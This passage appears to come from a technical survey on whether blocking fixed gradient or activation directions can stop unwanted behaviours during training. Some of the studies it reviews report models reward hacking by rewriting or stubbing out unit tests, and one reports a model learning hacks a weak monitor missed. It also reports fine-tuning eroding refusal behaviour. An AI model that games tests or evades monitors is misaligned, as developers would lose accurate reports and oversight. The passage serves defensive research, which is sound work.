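An overlap also has to be compared with the value expected by chance, which is k/n for two random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space. In the example that is 2/4, so an overlap of 0.50 is no better than chance. For two-dimensional subspaces of a million-dimensional space, the same score would be strong evidence that the subspaces are related.

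### The directions of highest curvature

The claim that gradient subspaces soon settle goes back to Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer's *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018). They trained three ten-class image classifiers and computed the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its top ten eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The share of the gradient's squared length inside the subspace these directions span started small and soon rose close to 1.

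The subspace also changed little after about step 100, and from then on it overlapped substantially with the subspaces computed much later in training. The overlap between the subspace of the next ten eigenvectors and its later versions fell quickly. When Gur-Ari and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, the average overlap stayed roughly level up to nine dimensions, one less than the number of classes, and then declined.

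A stable subspace can contain eigenvectors that turn. Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, trained a small network on pictures of clothing with a learning rate too high for stable training. The loss spiked, and during the spikes the sharpest eigenvectors rotated. After a spike, the individual eigenvectors still pointed in different directions than before, but the subspace spanned by the top three was again close to the original. A developer who blocks only the strongest eigenvector could therefore end up blocking a direction that is no longer the strongest, even where blocking the whole group would still work. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its value during a spike reversed the rotation.

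This subspace is the wrong one for blocking an unwanted behaviour, though. It holds most of the gradient of the ordinary training loss, but when Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) removed it from every update in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, their networks trained about as well as with ordinary gradient descent. When they kept only the part of each update inside it, the loss stopped falling. Blocking it might therefore do little to stop a model from learning an unwanted behaviour. The gradient for an unwanted behaviour may also lie partly or entirely outside this subspace, among directions that were much less stable.

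### Small steps make any subspace look stable

An overlap close to 1 between neighbouring checkpoints can simply mean that the model has hardly moved. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, show this with a limit on turning like the one from Springer and colleagues:

overlap ≥ 1 − c ‖θ − θ′‖²,

where θ and θ′ are the weights at the two checkpoints and c doesn't depend on the step. Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore shrinks the largest possible shortfall from 1 by a factor of a hundred, whatever the subspace would do over a longer distance.

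They propose dividing by the distance moved:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖.

For example, an overlap of 0.9999 after a move of length 0.01 gives an instability of 1, while an overlap of 0.99 after a move of length 1 gives 0.1. The subspace in the first case turns ten times as fast per unit of distance, even though its overlap is higher. It turns about 0.57 degrees in a step of length 0.01, which could add up to 57 degrees over a hundred such steps if every turn went the same way.

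The corrected measure can mislead in the opposite way. Because √(1 − overlap) can't exceed 1, instability is low after a very long move even if the two subspaces have nothing in common. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore call a subspace stable only if its overlap is high and its instability is low.

They trained three small image classifiers with ten classes and tested subspaces of 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 dimensions. In the first two networks, subspaces of nearly every size overlapped almost perfectly from one checkpoint to the next, but only the nine-dimensional subspace also had consistently low instability. In the third, a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation (which rescales the activations within each batch), the overlap was again close to 1, but no size was stable.

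The number nine comes from the ten classes. Subtracting the average gradient over all examples from each class's average gradient gives ten vectors. Weighted by class size, they add up to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions. In the two networks that settled, this span nearly coincided with the top nine-dimensional subspace. Liao and Kyrillidis prove that it turns slowly when the curvature outside it is small. In the third network, the gap between the large and small eigenvalues had disappeared, and the span overlapped with the top subspace by only about 0.6.

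A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so the nine stable dimensions have no obvious counterpart there. *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient subspaces across checkpoints while training a language model with 130 million weights for 25,000 steps. The subspaces settled quickly in the attention layers' query and key matrices and in the feed-forward layers' gate matrices. They settled slowly or not at all in the value matrices and in the feed-forward layers' up and down matrices. They also settled more slowly in the middle layers than in those at either end.

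Jaiswal and colleagues prove that the dominant subspace converges, but their proof relies on the gradient shrinking as training finishes, which also shrinks the steps. Liao and Kyrillidis set out to separate this effect of smaller steps from real stability. The differences between layers are harder to explain by small steps alone, and they match where the eigenvalues have a clear gap. If behaviour gradients follow the same pattern, which nobody in these studies tested, a fixed block would become outdated sooner in some matrices than in others.

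### Subspaces in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might turn the directions faster because the model's own actions produce its training data, and those actions change as it learns. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) tested this on twelve simulated control tasks, such as walking and landing a spacecraft, with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. Each algorithm trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. For each network, the researchers computed the 100 directions of highest curvature after 100,000 interactions with the environment and compared them with the top 100 at later points, up to 500,000 interactions.

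The overlap fell as training went on but stayed well above zero in every case. It was often higher for the critic than for the actor, which corresponds to a language model under training. The actor and critic in PPO had only about 5,000 weights each, so two random 100-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 0.02.

The researchers estimated the curvature from as many as a million samples, far more than an ordinary update uses. Small-batch gradients lay less fully inside the subspace than full-sample gradients, because noise pushed them partly out of it. The effect was usually small here, but noise may account for some of the fall in overlap in other studies.

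### Two estimates from the same weights

Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, answered this for language models by measuring the apparent rotation when no training takes place. The main experiment used Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights. Thomas computed the gradient of a weight matrix on eight passages of text and took its 128 strongest singular directions, then repeated the estimate on eight other passages without changing the model's weights. If the gradient had a well-defined 128-dimensional subspace, the two estimates would agree.

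The Procrustes distance (which Thomas calls chordal) between two subspaces with no training between them was 0.725 of its maximum, averaged over four matrices. During training with *GaLore*'s scheme, the distance between the subspaces before and after a refresh was 0.742 of the maximum. These distances correspond to mean cosines of 1 − 0.725² = 0.47 and 1 − 0.742² = 0.45. Almost all of the apparent rotation was therefore present even without training between the two subspaces.

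Sampling noise can make even a single fixed direction appear to turn. Suppose the true gradient has length 1, and each estimate adds independent noise, also of length 1, at right angles to it. Two estimates then have a dot product of about 1 and lengths of √2 each, so their cosine is about 0.5 and they are about 60 degrees apart, even though the true gradient has not changed.

For a subspace, the problem is worse when the directions have similar strengths. In Thomas's matrices, the 128th singular value was on average 0.5% larger than the 129th. A slightly different batch of text is enough to reorder such directions, so a cutoff at 128 keeps a partly different set each time. The strongest directions, up to about 20, stood out from the rest and accounted for half of the gradient's squared length.

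Thomas also reports that only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible, ranging from 31 to 48 across matrices. This number is the overlap multiplied by 128, so it adds up partial agreement across all the directions, and 39 of them need not match exactly. It also includes chance agreement. Pythia-160M's matrices have 768 dimensions on their shorter side, so two random 128-dimensional subspaces would score 128 × 128/768, or about 21.

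This baseline changes how to read the results for larger models. Thomas ran a quicker version of the test on eleven models, including these four of different sizes:

| Model | Distance, as a share of the maximum | Effective shared directions | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.67 | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.73 | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.81 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
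| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 21 | 4 | 17 |

Thomas concludes that the reproducible core shrinks as models grow. But the number expected by chance falls at almost the same rate, because larger models have wider matrices, so most of the apparent shrinkage seems to come from matrix width. The general finding holds either way, because every language model tested, including versions of GPT-2, Qwen and Llama, had a same-step distance between 0.67 and 0.83 of the maximum. A vision model had a distance of 0.53 of the maximum.

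### How much real movement the test leaves room for

The distance is 0.725 between subspaces estimated at the same weights and 0.742 across a refresh, so most of it is noise. The reproducible part of the subspace could still have turned noticeably, because two random subspaces of this size would be only about 0.80 of the maximum apart. The distance across a refresh is therefore about a fifth of the way from the same-weights value to the value for unrelated subspaces.

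The two measurements also came from different states of the model, the first from a fully trained checkpoint and the second from a training run. Thomas repeated the same-step test at five points along Pythia-160M's original training and found distances of 0.648, 0.668, 0.700, 0.708 and 0.710. The distance across a refresh is about 60% of the way from the floor to the value for unrelated directions if the first of these is used as the floor, but only about a third of the way if the last is used. The floor for the finished model also differed by 0.015 between the main test and the repeat, nearly as much as the 0.017 gap that is supposed to measure the movement, so the test is too imprecise to distinguish slow turning from no turning.

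Thomas also measured how far the main directions of variation in Pythia-160M's gradients turn from one step to the next. They turned by about 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees, per step, and this rate barely changed with the text or the optimiser's settings. If every turn went the same way, the subspace would be at a right angle to its starting position after about 31 steps. Thomas doesn't give a same-step control for this rate, so it may also be mostly noise.

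### Why averaging didn't help

Averaging the gradient over N batches divides independent noise by √N, so 64 batches should reduce it by a factor of 8. The weak singular values in Thomas's experiment fell by a factor of only 2.5 to 4, so they were not mostly noise. The real gradient contains many weak directions with almost equal strengths, and even after averaging, these remain too close in strength to separate reliably.

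As a result, averaging 64 batches removed only 24% of the disagreement between two estimates in Pythia-160M, and 29% in a model with 2.8 billion weights. Thomas concludes that no amount of averaging would make the subspace well defined. The experiment doesn't establish this, because if the weak directions differ even slightly in true strength, enough data would eventually separate them, though that may be far more data than anyone would collect.

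Thomas also tried averaging over time, in a model with a billion weights. A moving average over about 10,000 steps reduced the movement at each refresh from 97% to 84% of the maximum, and barely changed how well the model predicted text. These percentages are hard to interpret. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space, the width of this model, would differ by only about 89%, so a figure of 97% would mean that successive subspaces overlap less than random ones would. Comparing the singular vectors one by one would give such high values, because it also counts reshuffling within the subspace, but Thomas reports using principal angles.

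An unstable subspace does little harm to a constraint like *GaLore*'s, which permits updates only within the subspace, because many different sets of directions serve equally well for making progress. In Thomas's runs, the permitted directions kept changing but held between 67% and 73% of the gradient's squared length throughout training. A blocking constraint can't swap one set of directions for another, because the unwanted behaviour can grow along any direction it misses.

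However, a developer can often block far fewer than 128 directions. Ten were enough to capture most of Chen and colleagues' refusal gradients, and averaging the differences between paired examples gives just one. Averaging works well for a single mean direction because there are no other directions of similar strength to confuse it with. If the noise in each example is ten times as long as the true mean gradient, two estimates have a cosine of 0.5 when each uses 100 examples, and 0.9 when each uses 900.

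### Directions tied to refusals

The measurements so far concern the ordinary training loss, but Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked a direction tied to a particular behaviour, refusal. In each layer, this refusal direction is the model's average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus its average at the end of harmless ones. Earlier work had found that strengthening a model's activations along this direction makes the model refuse, and removing that component makes it comply.

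They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with low-rank adapters on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues, for ten passes through the data. At several checkpoints they recomputed the refusal direction and its cosine with the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most in the first pass and only a little over the last five. In the two Llama models the drift tended to be larger in deeper layers. In Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers, though it was also large near the output.

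Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the training loss. If r is the original refusal direction in a layer and x is the activation at some token of the training answer, the penalty is

α · |rᵀx − rᵀx₀|,

summed over layers and tokens, where x₀ is the activation that the original model had at the same place. The penalty thus discourages movement along a direction that Du and colleagues computed once and never refreshed, but it doesn't forbid it. They tried a light penalty throughout training, and a strong penalty at first followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful requests, including several kinds of jailbreak, that the models answered without a recognisable refusal.

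| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty first, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty first, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on reasoning problems stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. The penalty also kept the recomputed refusal directions closer to the originals, especially in the deeper layers. Even without any penalty, the safety examples lowered Llama 2's figure to 35.3%.

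The results suggest that the early part of training matters most. Du and colleagues got better results from a strong penalty that they later switched off than from a light one that they kept on. Keeping a very light penalty on after the strong phase changed the results by only about three percentage points in either direction. But the strong phase also added about four training passes for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

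It is less clear that drift caused the loss of refusals. The penalty keeps the model's activations close to their old positions along the refusal direction, which could preserve refusals directly and reduce the drift as a side effect. Du and colleagues suggest that the high loss at the start produces large updates, so the first-pass drift may be large only because the weights moved far. Dividing the drift by the distance the weights moved, as Liao and Kyrillidis do, would show whether the direction also turned more per unit of distance.

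### A sudden turn in a rank-1 adapter

Research on emergent misalignment has measured a different kind of turn. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as risky financial advice. With a rank-1 adapter, most of what the model learns is in a single vector v, which makes its path easy to follow. Turner and colleagues (2025) compared the vector's position at step t with its positions five steps earlier and later, using the cosine between

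v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. Researchers linked a sharp turn in this path to the onset of misalignment.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) applied the same measure while alternating between bad and good training data. It found a sudden peak at step 200 but no correlation between that peak and the model's misalignment scores. Each training phase had several peaks and troughs, which grew larger in later phases. A turn in the path is therefore not a reliable sign that the behaviour is changing.

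The measure also needs a control for noise. In a space with many dimensions, two independent random moves are almost at right angles, so a vector that moves only at random gives a cosine near 0, the same as a real right-angle turn. Noise is most likely to look like a sharp turn when the vector is moving slowly and noise makes up most of each move. *An Emergent Mirage* partly guards against this by leaving out steps where the vector moved less than a set threshold.

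The refusal direction is a difference between activations and the adapter vector is part of the weights, so neither is a behaviour gradient. The gradient for a weight matrix combines the matrix's input with an error signal from later layers, so it can turn when either changes, even if the refusal direction stays the same. Likewise, an adapter's path can bend sharply while the direction that would most increase the behaviour remains the same. Measurements of update directions in reward-hacking runs have the same limitation.

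### Separating drift from noise

A developer can measure the behaviour gradient itself with a version of Thomas's same-step control. The first step is to divide the behaviour examples at random into two halves, A and B, and compute a behaviour gradient from each at the starting weights. Call these a₀ and b₀. After t steps, the developer computes a_t and b_t from the same two halves at the new weights. The cosine of the real turn is then approximately

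cos φ ≈ (a₀ · b_t) / √((a₀ · b₀)(a_t · b_t)).

Every product combines one half with the other, so noise specific to either half averages out. Comparing a₀ with a_t would make the direction look more stable than it is, because both contain noise from the same examples.

Suppose the true gradient has length 1 at both times and has turned by 37 degrees, and each estimate again contains noise of length 1. Two estimates from the start have a cosine of 0.5, or 60 degrees. An estimate from the start and one from step t have a cosine of 0.4, or 66 degrees. Using 66 degrees as the turn would greatly overstate it, and subtracting the two angles would give only 6 degrees, which understates it just as badly. The formula divides 0.4 by 0.5 to get a cosine of 0.8, which corresponds to the true 37 degrees.

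For a subspace with k dimensions, a rough equivalent is to subtract the chance level k/n from each overlap before comparing them. If the overlap is 0.5 at the same step, 0.4 across steps and 0.1 by chance, the subspace has kept (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 75%, of its reproducible agreement. The developer should repeat the comparison with several random splits, because a difference smaller than the spread between splits isn't evidence of drift. Also recording the distance ‖θ_t − θ₀‖ lets the developer compare runs with different learning rates.

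The examples should stay the same throughout, so that only the weights change. If the current model writes new answers, they may contain a different way of cheating, and their gradient would then differ even at the original weights. The control can't detect a mistake that both halves share, such as a template common to all the hacking examples.

Noise in the estimated direction weakens the block even though it doesn't count as drift. In the example, an estimate with noise of length 1 has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true gradient, so leakage is already 0.71 before training starts. After the 37-degree turn it is 0.82. Recomputing the direction from the same number of examples would bring it back to 0.71 at best. With ten times as many examples at the start and no refreshes, leakage would be 0.30 at first and 0.65 after the turn. A developer with a large same-step disagreement should therefore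 collect more examples, or block fewer directions, before refreshing more often.

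## Whether training can learn the behaviour through other directions

Training may still teach the behaviour through directions the developer left open, even if the blocked direction stays accurate throughout. Refreshing the constraint more often doesn't fix this, because the blocked direction isn't out of date.

### Learning without most of the gradient

Most of the gradient soon lies along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Song, Ahn and Yun removed those directions from every update, and their networks still trained about as well as usual. When they confined the updates to those directions, training stalled. They tested three small networks: a three-layer fully connected network on 5,000 images of digits, a three-layer convolutional network on 5,000 small photographs, and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. In each case they used as many directions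 as there were classes, which was ten for the images and two for the sentences.

Each network trained normally until the top directions held more than 95% of the gradient's length. The block then began, leaving less than a tenth of the gradient's squared length for training to use. Both networks still had plenty to learn, with training accuracy at only about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

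The formula for the blocked run removes the top directions at the current weights, so the block was updated at every step, and stale directions can't explain why it failed to slow learning. A fixed block on the same number of directions would presumably not have hindered learning any more than this one did, because it would have missed part of the top subspace as that subspace rotated. Song and colleagues didn't test a fixed block.

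They explain the result with a loss shaped like a steep-sided valley, such as

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

At the point (0.01, 0.5) the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length lies along x. But x is already almost zero, so nearly all the remaining distance to the minimum is along y. Noise from small batches keeps pushing the weights slightly up the valley's steep sides, so the steep direction dominates the gradient. When Song and colleagues switched to computing the gradient on all the data at once, the weights settled on the valley floor and the gradient soon had almost no component in the top directions.

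A developer who blocked x here would measure a leakage of only 0.05, yet training would still bring y to zero. Low leakage therefore doesn't guarantee that a block slows learning much. Averaging over more examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because even the exact gradient at (0.01, 0.5) points almost entirely along x.

Looking at many steps together would help, since movement along x keeps reversing while movement along y adds up. Song and colleagues mention that other researchers trained an image classifier within 15 directions taken from the path of an earlier training run. This is a reason to choose which directions to block using the total weight change of a copy that learned to cheat.

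The choice of optimiser can make the open directions matter more. When Song and colleagues trained the transformer with full-batch gradient descent, adding momentum raised the average effective learning rate outside the top subspace from 0.010 to 0.083 and lowered it inside from 0.010 to 0.007. Whether updates inside or outside the top subspace lower the expected loss also depends on the step size, and *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the conditions.

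### Learning in small random subspaces

An older line of research asks how few directions a network needs in order to learn at all. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote a network's D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix with d columns and z holds the only d numbers that training can change. This is a permitting constraint with random directions. They raised d until the network reached 90% of its ordinary performance, and called that value the intrinsic dimension of the task.

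| Task | Weights | Random directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
| Playing Pong from the screen | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Memorising random labels for digits | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 1,248,424 | more than 500,000 |

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model requires adjusting even fewer numbers relative to the model's size. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights. It needed 207 numbers to learn to recognise paraphrased sentences and 774 to recognise duplicate questions. Larger models and easier tasks tended to require fewer.

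These results suggest that a block on a few directions will seldom make a task unlearnable. If the solutions to a task form a flat set with D − d dimensions, a random block on m directions leaves D − m dimensions for training. Two flat sets in general position meet when their dimensions add up to at least D, so solutions remain within reach as long as

m ≤ D − d.

For the fully connected digit network, the developer would have to block more than 198,460 randomly chosen directions out of 199,210 before the solutions disappeared. Blocking them is no easier in bigger networks. Li and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, so nearly every extra weight added another dimension to the set of solutions.

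But a developer chooses which directions to block, and blocking one direction can make a task unlearnable if every solution requires movement along it. Li and colleagues illustrate intrinsic dimension with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. The intrinsic dimension is 10, and blocking 900 random directions would still leave a solution. However, blocking the single direction that raises every weight in the first group equally would hold that group's sum constant, leaving no solution unless the sum was already 1.

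Something similar can happen in a real network, though with many more directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examined how small changes to a network's starting weights affect its final weights. When it restricted training to the directions in which such changes survive almost unaltered, the network made no progress. (The paper calls these directions the "bulk", but they are not the ones Song and colleagues call by that name.) This restriction blocked all the other directions, roughly 1,750 of them. Training within about 300 of the blocked directions worked well. So a block can prevent learning if it covers the right directions, but this one covered far more than ten, and finding the directions required a completed training run.

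A solution may exist in the remaining space without gradient descent finding it. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the usual estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on the optimiser and on how much loss the researcher tolerates. Li and colleagues trained the humanoid and Pong players with an evolutionary method that doesn't use gradients, so their measurements for those tasks may not apply to gradient descent.

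None of these studies measured the intrinsic dimension of reward hacking, but it is probably small. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the models tried to rewrite the tests in many attempts from the first training step, so they only needed to learn a version that worked. A task that requires so little further learning is hard to block unless every version of it depends on the blocked directions, as with the sum in the example.

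### Reinforcement learning and principal directions

Some directions are a poor choice for a block because reinforcement learning barely uses them. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how training changes a model's principal directions, which are the strongest singular directions of each pretrained weight matrix. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards hardly rotated these directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. The individual weights that contribute most to these directions also changed less often during reinforcement learning than expected by chance. Models trained as agents or on human preferences showed the same pattern.

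Rounding explains part of this. The models' weights were stored in a format with about three significant digits, so a weight has to change by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% before its stored value changes. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding hides more of their changes. Zhu and colleagues say rounding amplifies the effect but does not cause it, since the optimiser worked at higher precision.

Their theory doesn't settle the question either. Like Springer and colleagues' bound, it bounds the sine of the angle by which the principal directions turn by the size of the weight change divided by a gap, here the gap between singular values. The bound holds for small updates in any direction, so it explains why a small change leaves the principal directions in place, but not why reinforcement learning would avoid them.

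Zhu and colleagues ran a more useful experiment for this question. They used only the pretrained model to choose which weights to freeze and never revised the choice, so this was a fixed constraint that blocked movement along the axes of individual weights. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, and the table gives its average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
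|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Only the principal half | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Only the non-principal half | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Only small weights | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| A random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Freezing the principal half lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Freezing the other half lowered it by three or four, so that half was more useful, but the model still trained without it. We can't tell what share of the improvement remained, because the comparison doesn't include the model's accuracy before training. The results suggest that reinforcement learning can work around a block on hundreds of millions of axes, even when the block stays in place for the whole run.

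A developer who blocked the strongest directions of the pretrained weights would therefore have little reason to expect this to prevent reward hacking. The same worry applies to the strongest directions of a model's activations, which methods such as GPM protect. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found that the directions through which reinforcement learning controls a task lie mostly outside the main activation subspace, where activations vary little. It tested only tasks such as mathematics and coding.

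None of this rules out a block built from the gradients of hacking answers, because an update can avoid the principal directions of the weights and still have a few dominant directions of its own. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the largest singular component of the weight change accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning, but not for most of the change's squared norm, and the remaining singular values declined slowly. Ranking directions by size alone could therefore underestimate how much the first one matters, while blocking only that direction would leave most of the update unconstrained.

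If supervised fine-tuning moves a model in different directions from reinforcement learning, a developer who relies on a copy fine-tuned on written examples of cheating may block the wrong directions. A copy that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning would be a better guide.

Zhu and colleagues also found that five reinforcement learning runs from one model changed many of the same weights, despite using different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Honest problem-solving and cheating may therefore use many of the same weights. If so, freezing those weights would hinder both.

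### Incidental damage and reward pressure

In continual learning, a network forgets an old skill as a side effect of training on something else. In reward hacking, by contrast, the reward favours the behaviour that the developer wants to block.

To see what this changes, write the direction in which training pushes the weights as h + cb. Here b is the behaviour gradient scaled to length 1, c says how strongly the reward favours the behaviour, and h is everything else that training is trying to teach. If P now stands for the projection that removes the blocked directions, a small step changes the behaviour in proportion to

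b · P(h + cb) = b · Ph + c‖Pb‖².

The length ‖Pb‖ is the leakage. When a developer protects a skill while training on unrelated data, c is zero and only the first term remains. That term can have either sign, and the training objective doesn't favour the harmful sign. In reward hacking, c is positive, so the second term adds to the behaviour at every step unless leakage is exactly zero.

With a leakage of 0.1, the second term is 1% of what it would be without the block. If hacking would otherwise take over in 50 steps, it would take about 5,000 with the block, other things being equal. Adam can shorten this delay because it enlarges small gradients. If the leaked part made up nearly all of the remaining gradient, the slowdown would be closer to a factor of 10 than 100.

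Even a leakage of zero doesn't cover hacks unlike the developer's examples, such as early exits when the examples overwrite the tests. The reward reinforces such a hack as soon as the model stumbles on it, whereas an unrelated training task provides no such search for alternatives. (Fine-tuning on harmful answers does push directly against refusals, so it resembles reward hacking more than fine-tuning on harmless data does.)

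*From Rebound to Remedy* shows that a model can change how it cheats while the activation direction associated with cheating stays almost the same. In early attempts, the model rewrote the tests with checks that its own solutions then failed. In later ones, it replaced the checks with print statements. The activation direction for taking shortcuts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the original model and the model trained with access to the tests. The researchers computed this direction from sentences unrelated to code, so the result is only weak evidence about weight gradients.

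Pressure of this kind can also defeat a penalty. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) penalised the hacks that a weak monitor detected while training Qwen3-8B on a coding task, and the model learned to hack in ways that the monitor missed. The paper's method, GRAFT, instead confines hacking to certain weights during training and then deletes those weights. A constraint that blocks hacking leaves the reward for it in place, so training still favours any other way of earning that reward. With GRAFT, the model can earn it through weights that the developer will delete, which may reduce the pressure on the remaining weights to learn hacking.

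GRAFT's results are also somewhat encouraging for blocking. In toy environments, detecting some forms of a hack was enough to suppress the undetected forms too. If different hacks share much of the network, blocking directions from one might also hinder others. But those experiments also penalised detected hacks and didn't block any directions.

### Whether the honest solution can win first

A temporary block can be enough if it holds hacking back until the model can solve the problems honestly, because hacking may then add little reward. For example, if training subtracts the average reward and every attempt already earns 3.5, a hack that also earns 3.5 gets no reinforcement.

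Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts are correct solutions and 1% are early exits, which the block doesn't cover, and that both earn 3.5. In a simple model where training can adjust the tendency towards each kind of answer separately, each tendency rises at a rate of

p × (3.5 − average reward),

where p is the current probability of that kind of answer. Correct solutions then gain faster and their lead over early exits keeps widening. If only 0.5% of attempts were correct, the early exits would pull ahead instead. A block on test overwriting could therefore decide the outcome if overwriting was the only hack more common than honest success.

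Real training favours honest solutions less than this model does. The same few lines of code can exit early on every problem, so each time the hack succeeds, it becomes more likely across the whole dataset. Correct solutions differ between problems, so practice on one may help only a little with the next.

The experiments in *From Rebound to Remedy* are consistent with this race. On medium and hard problems, both Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B returned to rewriting the tests after about 25 steps, in all five repetitions. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving the problems honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, returned to hacking. The researchers also limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, hacking took over sooner in both models.

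None of these runs included a block, but constraining directions can delay hacking substantially. Deng and colleagues used a fixed constraint that permitted training in only a few directions. Hacking normally took over within about 50 steps, but under this constraint it had not done so after 400, and accuracy without the loophole held up. A block leaves nearly all directions open, so its delay could be much shorter.

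A developer can roughly estimate the risk that training will learn an unblocked hack by first sampling many attempts from the starting model and counting the correct solutions and the hacks that the block doesn't cover. If correct solutions are rare, starting with easier problems is likely to help more than blocking a few more directions. The risk can return when training moves to harder problems, because honest attempts start to fail again and any hack that still works gets above-average reward.

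## Setting a refresh interval

Recomputing the blocked directions requires extra gradients, so a developer who doesn't trust a fixed constraint has to decide how often to do it. Sun and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of fixed and refreshed directions in a language model, though they did so to protect general skills rather than to block an unwanted behaviour.

### Fixed and refreshed directions in safety training

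Their method, OGPSA, represents general skills with two small reference sets. One contains 200 requests with good answers, for helpfulness, and the other contains 200 questions with correct answers, for truthfulness. Training then works as follows:

1. Every K steps, draw a small batch from each reference set and compute the gradient of its loss at the current weights.
2. Make the two gradients orthonormal, dropping the second if it adds almost nothing to the first.
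3. At every step, remove the safety gradient's components along these two directions and update the weights with the remainder.

Each refresh replaces the old directions, so the method never blocks more than two at once. The fixed version runs the first two steps only once, before training.

The comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Supervised training made three passes through them in batches of 128, or about 234 steps. Preference training, which makes the refusal more likely relative to an unsafe answer, made one pass, or about 78 steps. The standard refresh intervals were 30 steps for supervised training and 5 for preference training. A supervised run therefore computed its directions eight times and a preference run sixteen times, including once at the start of each run.

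The tables give scores in per cent, and higher is better. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, IFEval tests whether the model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. StrongReject measures how well the model resists harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks.

| Supervised training | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
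| Original model | 3.33 | 64.33 | 73.50 | 44.83 |
| No projection | 0.79 | 57.30 | 72.00 | 90.48 |
| Fixed directions | 1.02 | 58.04 | 73.29 | 89.04 |
| Refreshed every 30 steps | 3.61 | 63.03 | 73.21 | 87.43 |
| Refreshed every 15 steps | 3.56 | 64.14 | 72.29 | 87.69 |
| Refreshed every 5 steps | 3.68 | 61.92 | 71.36 | 89.76 |

| Preference training | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
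| Original model | 3.33 | 64.33 | 73.50 | 44.83 |
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.22 | 73.43 | 63.60 |
| Fixed directions | 1.50 | 60.81 | 74.93 | 65.07 |
| Refreshed every 10 steps | 2.91 | 61.92 | 72.93 | 65.04 |
| Refreshed every 5 steps | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.79 | 72.64 |
| Refreshed every 2 steps | 3.49 | 59.89 | 72.36 | 80.59 |

On SimpleQA, the fixed directions recovered about a tenth of the performance lost in supervised training and none of that lost in preference training. Refreshed directions recovered all of it in both, except at the longest refresh interval in preference training. On IFEval, directions refreshed every 30 steps recovered about four fifths of the performance lost in supervised training, compared with a tenth for the fixed directions.

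In both kinds of training, the run with fixed directions scored higher on MMLU than any refreshed run, and the run with the most frequent refreshes scored lowest.

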